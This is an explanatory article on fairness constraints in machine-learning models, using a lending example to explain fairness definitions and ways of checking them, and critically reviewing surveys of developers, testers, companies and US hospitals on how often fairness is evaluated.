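# Fairness constraints in AI models: whether they are evaluated in practice, and how testers and developers differ

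## What is a fairness constraint, and what counts as evaluating one?

Banks and employers use machine learning models to help decide who gets a loan or a job interview. These models learn from past cases, and their decisions can favour one group over another without anyone intending it. Leaving race or sex out of the data does not prevent this, because a model can often infer them from other details, as Hardt, Price and Srebro pointed out in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). Developers can respond to the problem by setting a fairness constraint while they build the model. This is a limit on how far the model's results may differ between groups. The largest difference allowed is called the tolerance, and the characteristic that defines the groups, such as sex or race, is called the protected attribute.

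The limit may not hold in the finished system, so someone has to check. The check depends on which difference the developers chose to limit and how they limited it.

### A lending example

Suppose a lender's model approves 500 of 1,000 applicants in group A and 140 of 400 in group B. The selection rate, meaning the share of a group that receives the favourable decision, is 50% in group A and 35% in group B, a gap of 15 percentage points. The impact ratio, which divides one group's selection rate by that of the most selected group, is 35/50, or 0.70. A US rule of thumb for hiring, the four-fifths rule, flags ratios below 0.8. Group B would need 160 approvals to meet that standard.

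The same gap between two groups' selection rates can correspond to very different ratios. Rates of 90% and 80% differ by ten percentage points and have a ratio of 0.89, while rates of 20% and 10% also differ by ten points but have a ratio of 0.5. A tolerance is therefore hard to interpret unless the developers say whether it limits the gap or the ratio.

Neither figure takes account of who would repay. Suppose that 600 people in group A and 160 in group B would repay a loan, and that the approvals fall out like this:

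| | Would repay | Approved among them | Would not repay | Approved among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 600 | 450 (75%) | 400 | 50 (12.5%) |
| Group B | 160 | 120 (75%) | 240 | 20 (8.3%) |

Let D = 1 stand for an approval, Y = 1 for an applicant who would repay, and G for the applicant's group. Demographic parity requires equal selection rates:

P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B)

The lender misses this by 15 points. Equal opportunity, which Hardt and colleagues proposed, compares only the people who would repay, and requires equal true positive rates:

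P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

Here the lender does perfectly, with 75% in both groups. Equalised odds is stricter. It requires the same equality among people who would repay and also among people who would not:

P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 0 and y = 1

The lender fails this definition by about four percentage points, because it approves 12.5% of the bad risks in group A and 8.3% of those in group B. Its 1,400 decisions meet only one of the three definitions of fairness.

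The definitions conflict because the groups have different base rates: 60% of group A would repay and 40% of group B. A model that predicted repayment perfectly would approve exactly those shares, so it would satisfy equalised odds but miss demographic parity by 20 points. Suppose instead that the lender raised group B's selection rate to 50%. That takes 60 more approvals, but only 40 of the unapproved applicants in group B would repay, so at least 20 of the new loans would go to people who default. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related conflict for models that give each person a probability. The scores cannot be equally well calibrated in both groups while also having the same average across groups for people who would repay, and the same average across groups for people who would not, unless the base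 rates are equal or prediction is perfect. Even if these conditions only have to hold approximately, the data must come close to one of those two cases.

Developers therefore have to choose a definition of fairness. A tester who measures a different one may learn something useful about the system but has not evaluated the developers' constraint.

### The constraint as an optimisation problem

Ordinary training searches for the model that makes the fewest errors. A fairness constraint narrows the search. If S(A) and S(B) are the two selection rates and t is the tolerance, the problem becomes:

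minimise P(D ≠ Y) subject to |S(A) − S(B)| ≤ t

With a tolerance of five points (t = 0.05), the lender's model is not an acceptable solution, however accurate it is. For equal opportunity, the developers would use the two true positive rates instead of the selection rates.

The gap that a tolerance allows between groups depends on which rates the formula compares. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) compares each group's rate with the overall rate rather than with the other group's. The lender approves 640 of 1,400 applicants overall, or 45.7%. Group A is 4.3 points above that and group B is 10.7 points below, so a tolerance of 11 points would allow these decisions even though the groups are 15 points apart. When two groups are the same size, the gap between them can reach twice the tolerance. *Private Rate-Constrained Optimization with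 Applications to Fair Learning* (2025) instead compares each group with everyone outside it, which for two groups is the gap between them. Someone who reads "tolerance: 0.11" in a configuration file needs to know which comparison the software uses.

Limits on differences in approval rates are hard to impose directly when training neural networks, because the usual training methods need a quantity that changes gradually and an approval is either yes or no. In *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025) therefore limit differences in loss, a graded measure of how wrong the predictions are. They require each group's average loss to stay within a set distance of the mean across groups. A model could meet that requirement and still approve the groups at quite different rates. Kliachkin and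 colleagues also note that no existing algorithm comes with guarantees for constrained problems this general, so a developer who specifies a limit cannot assume that the trained model meets it.

### Data, training and thresholds

Developers can intervene in the data before training, in the training itself, or in the outputs afterwards, a standard division that *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) follows. Not all of these interventions are constraints in the strict sense.

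Methods that adjust the training data are usually better called "bias mitigation" than fairness constraints. A lender might reweight its past cases so that repayment is no longer correlated with group membership in the training data. This may well narrow the gap between groups in the model's decisions, but the procedure sets no limit on that gap. When Agarwal and colleagues tested reweighting on four data sets, it often left substantial differences between groups.

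During training, developers can impose the limit itself, as in the formula above, or they can add a penalty for a wide gap to the training objective and trade it off against accuracy. The two look similar in code, but Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that the difference is large in practice. In a small experiment, they required a classifier's average predicted probability for one class to be at least 70%, a condition much like a floor on a selection rate. They tried 20 penalty weights across six orders of magnitude, and none landed on the target. The 14 smallest left the average at 54% or less, and the other six pushed it to 75% or more. A constrained method, which raises the weight during training whenever the model breaks the limit, reached the target with 15 of 20 settings. Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer search might have found a penalty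 weight that worked. They also object, more convincingly, that although anyone can measure the gap a penalised model ends up with, there is no stated level to compare it with. A developer can also relax the requirement by lowering a weight, which looks like routine tuning.

A fairness constraint can also be applied after a model has been trained. Many lending models produce a score, and the lender approves everyone above a cut-off. Hardt and colleagues showed how to pick a separate cut-off for each group to minimise the loss from errors while keeping true positive rates equal. This equality is a constraint because the cut-offs must satisfy it. *Randomized multi-class classification under system constraints* (2025) applies the same idea to decisions with more than two possible outcomes. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the lender has to know each applicant's group when it makes the decision,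 and it may not have that information.

It is hard to say how common strict constraints are. *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025) reports them in about a fifth of the GitHub projects it examined. It is also not always clear what a given tool guarantees. In *BiMi Sheets*, Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025) sort methods by whether they guarantee that a constraint holds, offer an adjustable strength, or do neither. They searched the online documentation of 20 methods in well-known toolkits and found nothing on this point for five of them. A developer who reweights data and a developer who sets a five-point limit might both say that they build fairness into their models, but only the second has set a number that a tester can check.

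### What "evaluating" can mean

Even a number is not enough if the requirement around it is vague. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos, 2025) quotes a specification under which a loan system must "ensure that applicants are treated fairly regardless of their financial background". No test could show whether a system meets that requirement. Choosing the measure after seeing the results is no better. *How is fairness measured in practice?* (Putman, Lewis and Rudoler) counts 144 distinct fairness metrics in 312 research articles and describes the worry that organisations will report only the metrics on which their system does well. For example, the lender could truthfully report that it treats creditworthy applicants in both groups identically, and leave out the 15 points.

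Suppose the lender's developers have written a proper constraint that selection rates in the two groups may differ by at most five percentage points. "Evaluating" it could still mean any of three activities.

An implementation check tests whether the developers coded and applied the constraint as specified. The tester confirms that the program reads the right column as the protected attribute, that the tolerance is 0.05 and not 0.5, that the software compares the groups with each other and not with the overall rate, and that the model in service is the one trained under the constraint. An outcome check measures the difference between groups on data not used in training. In their experiments, Agarwal and colleagues trained on three quarters of each data set and measured violations on the remaining quarter. Monitoring means repeating the outcome check on the system in use.

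The lender can pass one of these checks and fail another. Suppose the code is correct and the model approves 48% of group A and 44% of group B in the training data. The lender passes the implementation check. But among the example's 1,400 new applicants, the model approves 50% of group A and 35% of group B, so the lender fails the outcome check by ten points. A constraint that holds on the training data can fail on new cases even when the code is correct.

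The outcome check can also pass when a mistake has left the constraint switched off. If applicants in the test sample happen to have similar finances in both groups, the gap might be only three points, but nothing in the system is holding it down, and a different set of applicants could widen it. Monitoring covers changes after release, which a single check at release cannot predict. For example, a model might pass both checks in January and drift past the tolerance by September because the lender has begun advertising somewhere new.

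The difficulty of the outcome check also depends on the definition. To check demographic parity, the lender needs only its decisions and the applicants' groups, but to check equal opportunity it needs to know who would have repaid, which it never learns for the 760 people it turned down. A real lender would therefore have to estimate part of the table above.

### Developers, testers and outside auditors

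Who can carry out these checks depends a good deal on access. A developer (anyone who designs or trains the model, including a data scientist) can usually see the code, the training data and the tolerance. That is enough for an implementation check and, if some data is held back from training, for an outcome check too. Monitoring is less certain because the developer may have moved to another project by the time the model is making decisions.

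A tester is a quality assurance worker who checks the system before or after release. Testers typically have the running system and a written list of requirements. They may not have the training code or the protected attribute, perhaps because the organisation restricts access to the attribute for privacy reasons. Without the attribute, a tester can see that the lender approved 640 of 1,400 people but can't work out the two groups' approval rates of 50% and 35%. If the requirements don't mention the fairness constraint, the tester may not know it exists.

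An outside auditor is a person or body outside the developing organisation that examines the system. Unless the lender or the law grants more access, the auditor may have only records of decisions, outcomes and groups. These records are enough to measure every gap defined above but not to explain one, as Hardt and colleagues showed by constructing two cases. In one, the best-predicting score draws on group membership or a close substitute for it. In the other, it draws only on something like wealth, which differs between the groups and directly affects repayment. Many people would judge the two cases differently, but the records are statistically identical, so no test that uses only those records can tell them apart. The auditor in the lending example could measure the 15-point gap and compare it with an external standard such as the four-fifths rule, but could not know whether the lender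 had broken a limit of its own, or had ever set one, unless someone inside disclosed it.

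## Do testers and developers rate fairness constraints differently?

In *Ethics Practices in AI Development*, Baldwin, Ghanavati and Woersdoerfer (2025) surveyed 414 people working in AI in 43 countries and asked developers and testers which methods they use against bias. Of the developers who answered, 33.33% said they implement fairness constraints in their models, and 20% of the testers who answered said they evaluate whether such constraints are implemented correctly.

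The survey does not show that developers build fairness constraints that testers then neglect. Only 15 testers answered, so a gap of this size could easily arise by chance, and testers and developers answered different questions.

### Who took part

Baldwin and colleagues posted their paper in August 2025 and revised it that December, but they collected the answers in August and September 2024. Most participants came from Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in studies. The researchers recruited 450 adults there who spoke fluent English, used AI tools at least once a week, knew common programming languages, had more than two years of work experience and worked in software-related industries. Prolific does not let researchers select people by role, so the team filtered by industry and relied on participants to report their own jobs. Of the 450 recruits, 120 did not finish.

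The other participants responded to posts on sites such as Reddit, LinkedIn, Hugging Face and Kaggle. They needed at least two years of experience in AI development or research, and could enter a raffle for one of four $25 gift cards. The posts drew 356 responses, of which 200 were complete.

Baldwin and colleagues then removed people who had finished in under three minutes, given the same answers as someone else or written in a language other than English. They also removed 24 people whose answers looked AI-generated because they were unusually long or repeated the same vocabulary and sentence structure. This left 276 people from Prolific and 138 from the other sites. The number of complete responses fell by 116, from 530 to 414, but they itemise only about 70 removals and do not account for the rest.

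The final group included 201 people who worked for companies in North America, 118 in Europe, and 95 in other or unspecified places. Nearly half (195) were developers, a category that also included software architects and data scientists. Only 29 were testers, a category that combined quality assurance engineers with IT maintenance staff, some of whom may never test a model.

All 414 people answered the same twelve background questions. Baldwin and colleagues then separated the 307 with professional experience of developing AI from the 107 without it, and gave the experienced group extra questions that depended on their role. This was to keep the questionnaire short, since people tend to abandon surveys that take more than half an hour. As a result, only 142 developers and 20 testers received the questions about bias. Members of the researchers' laboratory tried out the questions beforehand,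 but there was no pilot study with practitioners.

### The answers on bias

Developers selected the methods they use to mitigate bias, and testers selected the techniques they use to identify it. Both groups could choose more than one. The table shows the main answers, with the number of people each percentage implies.

| Role | Method | Share | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Evaluating the model's results | 60.14% | 83 of 138 |
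| Developers | Including diverse and representative training data | 48.55% | 67 of 138 |
| Developers | Conducting regular audits and testing | 44.20% | 61 of 138 |
| Developers | Conducting regular data cleaning | 43.48% | 60 of 138 |
| Developers | Implementing fairness constraints in the model | 33.33% | 46 of 138 |
| Developers | Using bias-aware algorithms | 28.26% | 39 of 138 |
| Developers | Fine-tuning decision boundaries | 25.36% | 35 of 138 |
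| Testers | Identifying vulnerable groups and testing results for them | 66.67% | 10 of 15 |
| Testers | User testing with diverse groups | 60% | 9 of 15 |
| Testers | Evaluating correct implementation of fairness constraints | 20% | 3 of 15 |

The counts are calculated from the percentages. Every developer percentage matches a whole number of people out of 138, which suggests that four of the 142 developers skipped the question. (138 people also came from the online forums, but this is a coincidence.) For the testers, 15 is the only total up to 20 that fits all three percentages, so five of the 20 did not answer.

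Fairness constraints were far from the most popular choice among either testers or developers. Baldwin and colleagues write that testers give them "similarly low priority" as developers do, so they do not themselves claim that the two roles differ.

The 33% figure for developers is only a rough measure of how many use fairness constraints, because the answer options overlap. A developer who equalises true positive rates by setting separate cut-offs for each group is applying a fairness constraint, but might well describe it as fine-tuning decision boundaries. Another might select fairness constraints after only reweighting the training data.

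### Could the gap be due to chance?

Three of 15 testers ticked the box. Two more would have raised the testers' share to 33.33%, the same as the developers'.

A confidence interval shows how uncertain such a small sample leaves the true share. The simplest textbook formula works badly here, and gives the testers a lower limit just below zero. The Wilson interval avoids this. For a share s among n people, its 95% limits are:

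(s + z²/2n ± z√(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

The share is 20% among the 15 testers, with a 95% interval of 7% to 45%. Among the 138 developers it is 33%, with an interval of 26% to 42%, which lies entirely inside the testers' interval. The 95% interval for the gap between the groups runs from testers being 29 percentage points below developers to 13 points above them.

Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.39. Researchers usually want a value below 0.05 before they call a difference statistically significant. Of the 153 people, 49 ticked a box about fairness constraints. If role made no difference, an average of about 4.8 of the 15 testers would have ticked one. Chance alone would produce three or fewer 23% of the time. The test also counts surpluses that are no more likely than a count of exactly three, which here means seven or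 more, and chance would produce those 16% of the time. The p-value is the sum of these two probabilities.

The sample was too small to detect anything but a very large difference. Given the developers' answers, the testers' share would have been significantly lower only if at most one of the 15 testers had ticked the box. If the true rates were 33% and 20%, a survey would need about 170 people in each role to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This survey had 29 testers, including those without experience of AI development.

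These calculations also treat the participants as a random sample, but people chose to take part, and five of the eligible testers (a quarter) skipped the question. If all five had answered, the testers' share could have been from 15% (if none ticked the box) to 40% (if all did).

The evidence is stronger for a difference between methods within each role. Among developers, 83 evaluate the model's results and 46 implement fairness constraints. The published figures do not include how many people ticked both, but the difference is statistically significant whatever the overlap. Among testers, ten test results for vulnerable groups and three evaluate the implementation of constraints. The p-value for this difference is between about 0.02 and 0.09, depending on the overlap, so the evidence is suggestive but weaker than for developers.

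The two techniques in that second comparison correspond to different kinds of evaluation. Testing results for vulnerable groups is close to an outcome check, and evaluating how a constraint was implemented is close to an implementation check. A tester who measured the example lender's 15-point gap would tick the box for testing results, but could truthfully leave the constraint box empty because they had never seen the training code. The 20% figure is therefore poor evidence that testers neglect fairness in general.

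### What a tick means

Participants ticked the methods they use but did not rate the importance of fairness constraints, so any statement about priorities is inferred from how many people ticked a box. A tester might think constraints are essential but work on a system that has none, and a developer might add one they think is pointless because a client insists on it.

The wording of the questions also makes a direct comparison difficult. Implementing a constraint is an obvious way to mitigate bias, but evaluating its implementation is a less obvious way to identify bias, because it shows whether the developers followed the specification and may reveal nothing about how the model treats each group. Some testers may do this work but consider it ordinary software testing.

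The most serious limitation is that Baldwin and colleagues did not match testers to developers on the same projects. A tester can only evaluate a constraint that exists, and the survey does not reveal how many of the 15 worked on a model with one. The three ticks could mean very different things:

| Testers whose model had a constraint | Share of them who evaluated it |
|---|---|
| 3 of 15 | 100% |
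| 5 of 15 | 60% |
| 15 of 15 | 20% |

The middle row assumes that constraints are as common in the testers' projects as in those of the developers who answered. Even then, 60% is a very uncertain estimate. If a third of all projects had a constraint and testers evaluated every one, there would still be about a 21% chance that three or fewer in a random group of 15 testers would tick the box. The survey is compatible with testers checking every constraint they encounter or ignoring most of them, so dividing 20% by 33% does not give the share of constraints that someone checks.

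Developers may also check their own constraints. Sixty-one of them said they conduct regular audits and testing, but their answers do not show whether this work covers those constraints. Testers may not always know about a constraint. Eight of 34 requirements analysts, who write down what a system must do, said they rarely or never include ethics principles in their documents.

Baldwin and colleagues did not ask why people do or do not evaluate fairness constraints, but a few answers to other questions are relevant. One tester said that their company does not assess ethical risks because "we currently lack the resources and processes". Of the people with AI experience who answered a question about risks to fairness and justice in their own role, 40.8% said there were none. Someone who sees no risk has little reason to build or check a constraint, but these answers came from several roles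 and were not specifically about constraints.

A survey comparing developers and testers would recruit both from the same teams, ask whether the model has a fairness constraint, and only then ask who checked it and how.

### Does role matter more generally?

The survey gives broader evidence on whether testers think about ethics differently from their colleagues. Participants rated their familiarity with nine ethics principles, including privacy, fairness and transparency, on a scale from 1 to 5. Those who had developed AI also reported how often they consider such principles in their work. Using a statistical model that separates the two sources of variation, Baldwin and colleagues found that familiarity varied more among people in the same role than between roles.

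Someone's job title is therefore a poor guide to how well they know the principles. Baldwin and colleagues call role a major predictor of whether people consider ethics in practice, but one of their own analyses gives this little support. They used LASSO, a method that discards predictors that add little, to choose among 150 possible predictors of how often people consider ethics. Role was not among the three it selected, which were familiarity with the principles, a positive view of the effects of regulation, and familiarity with a US executive order on AI.

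Baldwin and colleagues describe testers in one place as about as familiar with the principles as developers and requirements analysts, and in another as among the least familiar. The differences between roles in familiarity with the principles were not statistically significant (p = 0.10). Roles did differ significantly in familiarity with laws and official guidance, such as the EU's AI Act and the risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST (p = 0.0008). Testers and security staff knew these least well.

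Testers also seem to apply a narrower range of principles than most other roles, with privacy the main exception. But when Baldwin and colleagues asked how often people consider at least some of the principles, testers had the highest share who do so at least occasionally, at 92.3% compared with 85.4% of developers. The number of testers is again tiny, at 12 out of 13 people. If one more tester had answered "rarely", the figure would have fallen to 84.6%, below the developers'.

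Testers and developers answered some other questions similarly. Eight of 13 testers (62%) said their company assesses the ethical risks or impacts of its products, compared with 64.5% of 107 developers. Testers also appear to have some interest in AI ethics, since 11 of 15 called training in it extremely or somewhat important for their role.

Managers' answers suggest that responsibility for ethics is spread widely. Sixty-one managers were asked who has primary responsibility for making sure that people follow the principles, and could choose more than one answer. The AI development team and upper management were each chosen by 39 managers, and an ethics committee and the legal and compliance team by 26 each. The published answers have no separate category for testers, so a manager who relied on testers for this would probably have counted them as part of the development team.

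## How often do teams evaluate fairness, according to other surveys?

Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) report in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* that 57% of US hospitals that used predictive models in 2024 said they had checked all or most of those models for bias. Nearly 1,600 hospitals answered, so this figure is much more reliable than the one Baldwin and colleagues obtained from 15 testers. However, the hospitals reported on bias checks, which are close to outcome checks, while the testers reported on implementation checks.

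Chang and colleagues do not report how many of the hospitals' models had a fairness constraint. Other researchers have surveyed practitioners and companies, but mostly about related subjects, such as experience with fairness tools or the risks that worry executives. Their results roughly indicate how common fairness evaluation is, but they are much weaker evidence of how often anyone checks a constraint.

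### Surveys of practitioners

Ferrara, Sellitto and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness-aware machine learning engineering*, surveyed 117 practitioners in May and June 2023. They recruited on Prolific, which also supplied most of Baldwin and colleagues' participants, and asked for people who had worked on projects where fairness was a requirement. Of the 177 participants with experience of developing machine learning, 32 (18%) said they had never worked on such a project, and the researchers discarded their answers. The share among developers in general is probably higher, because the invitation asked people without this experience not to take part.

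Even in the selected group, some people had worked on fairness without a formal definition. Ferrara and colleagues asked about three kinds of definition: statistical ones such as demographic parity, ones that compare similar individuals, and ones based on cause and effect. Of the 117 practitioners, 86 had used at least one kind in a real project. It is unclear what the other 31 could have measured in an outcome check without such a definition.

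Experience with fairness tools was common. About 96 participants had some experience with Fairlearn, Microsoft's free toolkit, and 70 with IBM's AI Fairness 360. But developers can use these toolkits to reduce a gap between groups as well as to measure one, and Ferrara and colleagues did not ask how often participants ran checks. When they asked at which stage of a project each of five tools is useful, the most popular answer for every tool was performance and quality monitoring, which between 36 and 49 people chose, according to the paper's table. (The paper's text assigns two of these counts to data analysis.) Many practitioners therefore seem to think that checks belong in a running system, whether or not they carry them out.

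Participants also compared fairness with six other qualities, including accuracy and security, in the fields they knew best. In most fields, the majority considered fairness less important. In law, however, fairness ranked above accuracy, though only 17 people rated the group of fields that includes law.

*Fairness-aware practices from developers' perspective* (Voria, Sellitto and colleagues, 2025) reports a later survey from the same laboratory, at the University of Salerno. It took 28 practices from the research literature and asked people to rate each one's impact on fairness, how often practitioners apply it, and how much effort it takes, on scales from very low to very high. Rating all 28 would have taken too long, so the researchers divided them among three questionnaires, and each practice received only 47 to 56 of the 155 valid responses. Software engineers (65) and data scientists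 (54) were the largest groups. The researchers did not set out to recruit testers, so the ratings of testing practices come mainly from people who build models.

The list puts training and testing in a single stage, so a comparison between them has to use individual practices. The published results describe three of these fully enough:

| Practice | Impact on fairness | How often applied | Effort |
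|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a fairness term to the training objective | Average to high | No agreement | Average to high |
| Tuning training settings for fairness | Average to high | No agreement | Average to high |
| Mutation testing for causes of unfairness | Average to very high | No agreement | Among the lowest |

The first practice is the closest to a fairness constraint, although a term in the objective may be only a penalty. Mutation testing means making small deliberate changes to software or data and checking how they affect the results. The developers' frequency ratings for all three practices were spread fairly evenly across low, average and high, so the developers in this survey did not report building fairness into training more often than testing for it. They also rated testing as less work than building fairness into training, and at least as effective.

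Voria and colleagues conclude that practitioners underuse some effective practices in testing and validation. That conclusion is reasonable in comparison with data preparation, since the four practices with the highest frequency ratings all involve preparing data. But their statement that the later practices are applied with "low frequency" is too strong, because none of the 28 practices had mostly low ratings.

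Some of the ratings may be guesses. Participants answered "I have no idea" for only 4.3% of the frequency ratings, even though the list included specialised techniques such as mutation testing. Voria and colleagues take this as a sign that participants knew the practices well. Participants may also have felt able to rate a practice because they had just read a description of it, especially as each description included a worked example. By comparison, 21% of hospitals answered "don't know" to the simpler question of whether anyone had evaluated their own models for bias.

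### What interviews add

Boufaied and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners with different roles and levels of seniority, whose projects covered 23 countries. They found that teams validated fairness inconsistently and often had trouble doing so. Teams also left gaps in how they documented fairness requirements, which would make it difficult to check whether those requirements had been implemented.

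Some of the practitioners initially confused fairness with accuracy. A survey respondent who made this mistake might report evaluating fairness after measuring only how often the model is right. In the lending example, the model makes the right decision for 80% of group A and 85% of group B. An accuracy test would suggest that group B is slightly better off, and would miss the 15-point gap in selection rates.

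Twenty-six interviewees are too few to give a useful percentage for practitioners in general. But their confusion is a reason to expect that surveys overstate how many people evaluate fairness.

### Large companies

For *Responsible AI in the Global Context* (2025), Reuel, Connolly and colleagues surveyed senior executives at 1,000 companies in February and March 2024. They excluded companies with annual revenue below $499 million and focused on those that had identified specific AI risks or expected regulation within five years. The consultancy Accenture, where several of the researchers work, supported the study financially and helped collect the data.

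Only 29% of the companies named discrimination and fairness as a relevant risk of their use of AI. Privacy and data governance came first at 51%, followed by cybersecurity at 47% and reliability at 45%. The executives reported their companies' safeguards only for the risks they had named, so the other 71% never answered the questions about fairness measures. Some of these companies may still have compared performance across groups, because the survey's definition of reliability includes reliable performance across subgroups.

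Reuel and colleagues also gave each company two scores out of 100. Organisational maturity covers matters such as governance, training and support from senior leaders, while operational maturity covers safeguards in the AI systems themselves. Only 0.8% of companies reached the top level of operational maturity, compared with 9% for organisational maturity, and none reached it on both. Reuel and colleagues see a gap between planning and execution that may make companies look better prepared than they are.

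Part of this gap comes from the scoring. A company received 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 points for each organisational question, depending on its progress, but for each safeguard it received 100 points if the safeguard was fully in place and 0 otherwise. A company halfway through introducing everything could therefore score 50 for organisational maturity and 0 for operational maturity. The real gap between plans and practice is probably smaller than the one between 9% and 0.8%, though the published figures do not show by how much.

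Neither score measures fairness evaluation. Both average across many kinds of risk, and the operational score includes only the risks that a company named. A company could reach the top level without considering fairness.

### US hospitals

The hospital figures come from an information technology questionnaire that the American Hospital Association sends to the chief executive of every US hospital. The person who knows most about the hospital's systems, usually the chief information officer, fills it in. In 2024, 51% of the hospitals that Chang and colleagues studied responded, down from 58% in 2023. The researchers weighted the answers to correct for differences between hospitals that did and did not respond. Of the hospitals that gave a clear answer, 71% used predictive AI, for example to estimate which patients are likely to be readmitted.

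Those hospitals reported how many of their models they had evaluated:

| Evaluation | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All or most models, for bias | 44% | 57% |
| Some or few models, for bias | 29% | 17% |
| Any models, for bias | 73% | 74% |
| All or most models, for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Any models, for accuracy | 80% | 82% |

In both years, fewer respondents checked for bias than for accuracy, but the difference between the shares who did so for all or most models narrowed from 19 percentage points to 14.

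The share of hospitals that evaluate for bias depends heavily on how many of its models a hospital must have checked to be counted. According to the University of Minnesota's summary of a 2025 study led by its researcher Paige Nong, 61% of hospitals with predictive models evaluated them for accuracy and only 44% for bias. Chang and colleagues put the share that did any bias check in 2023 at 73%. The two results are compatible if Nong's team counted only hospitals that had checked all or most of their models, and the matching 44% suggests that they did. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* also counts hospitals this way.

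Chang and colleagues say they excluded missing answers from these percentages, but don't say whether they excluded "don't know" answers. If they included them, 74% of hospitals had checked at least some models for bias in 2024, 21% did not know, and about 5% said they had checked none. If they excluded them, about 58% of all hospitals with predictive models reported a bias check.

The hospitals ran these checks on their own data, according to Fierce Healthcare's article on Nong's study, *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, so the checks are more informative than a developer's check on the training data. But the published results do not show which groups the hospitals compared, which measure they used or how large a difference they would accept. A hospital that once compared a model's error rates for men and women could give the same answer as one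 that tests every model each month against a fixed tolerance.

Hospitals often divide responsibility for these checks among groups that are not clearly developers or testers. In 2024, 66% of hospitals named a committee or task force for predictive AI among those accountable for evaluation, 60% named the heads of departments or divisions, and 41% named IT staff, the lowest share. About three quarters of hospitals named more than one body.

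The sample is also less varied than its size suggests. Of the 2,080 hospitals that reported in 2024 whether they used predictive AI, 1,620 (78%) belonged to a group under common ownership or management. If one committee evaluates models for a whole group, the survey may count its work many times. Hospitals in such groups were more likely than independent ones to report evaluating their models.

According to Fierce Healthcare, Nong's team also found that hospitals were more likely to report local evaluation if they used models to predict inpatient risks than if they used them for outpatient follow-up or billing. Yet billing was the fastest-growing use that Chang and colleagues recorded, rising from 36% to 61% of hospitals with predictive AI between 2023 and 2024.

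### Has evaluation become more common?

The broadest evidence on change over time comes from *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), which reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in industry. The studies were published from 2019 to August 2025, and most were based on interviews. In the early studies, many participants had never tested a model for fairness. Those who had tested one often did so because of a public incident or because one person on the team pushed for it. In studies from about 2023 onwards, more participants described established procedures at their companies, and some teams looked for possible bias while they were still deciding what problem a model should solve.

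In the review, "fairness testing" includes finding and reducing sources of bias as well as measuring differences between groups. A team that rebalanced its training data might count even if it never checked the model's outcomes. The trend therefore partly reflects efforts to build fairness into models.

The difference between earlier and later studies might also reflect a change in who took part. One of the later studies that Deng and colleagues cite, by Smith and colleagues, interviewed practitioners who specialise in AI fairness. Such people unsurprisingly had procedures for testing it, and their answers are weak evidence about companies that employ no specialists. The number of studies also grew, from about 54 of the 161 before 2023 to 107 from 2023 onwards. With twice as many studies, a reviewer would expect to find more examples of established testing even if the share of companies that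 do it had stayed the same. Deng and colleagues cite eight studies for the early absence of testing and seven for the later procedures, but do not calculate how common either was.

Vaast, whose work the review describes, interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They perceived a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important. A change of sample cannot explain this result, but it concerns attitudes, not testing. The review also reports that a larger share of practitioners considered fairness important in a 2024 survey by Oldfield and colleagues than in a 2019 survey by Holstein and colleagues, but the two surveys sampled different people.

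The hospital survey comes closer to a proper test because it asked about bias evaluation in two successive years. The share of hospitals that checked all or most of their models rose by a statistically significant 13 points, while the share that checked any models barely changed. If mostly the same hospitals responded both times, the increase came mostly from hospitals that already checked some models and began checking more. Some doubt remains because the response rate fell, and hospitals with weak oversight may have been more likely to drop out. The weighting corrects for characteristics such as size and ownership, but cannot fully correct for differences in oversight.

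Deng and colleagues also describe a few studies of finance, human resources and healthcare, where laws on discrimination or privacy already apply. Organisations in these fields often officially required fairness testing but rarely provided systematic support or people with the right expertise, and the testing remained largely improvised.

Fairness evaluation has probably become more common. Changes in the samples could account for part of the trend in the review, but they cannot easily explain Vaast's result or all of the increase among hospitals. The size of the increase outside hospitals is unknown.

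### How common is evaluation overall?

The table sets out what each study measured.

| Study | Participants | Main result on prevalence | Kind of evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferrara and colleagues | 117 practitioners with experience of fairness, 2023 | 86 had used a formal definition of fairness | None measured directly |
| Voria and colleagues | 155 responses, 47 to 56 per practice | No agreement on how often practitioners use mutation testing or fairness terms in training | Several kinds of test, rated by frequency |
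| Boufaied and colleagues | 26 interviewees | Inconsistent validation | Mixed |
| Reuel and colleagues | 1,000 large companies, 2024 | 29% named fairness as a relevant risk | None measured directly |
| Chang and colleagues | 1,587 hospitals with predictive AI, 2024 | 74% checked some models for bias, 57% all or most | Outcome checks |
| Deng and colleagues | 161 studies, 2019 to 2025 | Testing rare at first, more established later | Mixed, including mitigation |

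The results look inconsistent because the surveys count different things. Practitioner surveys count people, several of whom may work on the same model. The hospital and company surveys count organisations, each of which may have many models. To find out how often models that affect people's lives are checked for fairness, a researcher would have to count models.

Even the hospital survey, the best of these, only places the share of models checked for bias between roughly 29% and 87%. This range assumes that every hospital has the same number of models, that "most" means more than half, and that the "don't know" answers are part of the total. The low figure assumes that the 57% of hospitals in the top category checked just over half of their models and the rest checked almost none. The high figure assumes that the 57% checked all of their models, the 17% in the next category checked half,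 and the hospitals that answered "don't know" had checked all of theirs.

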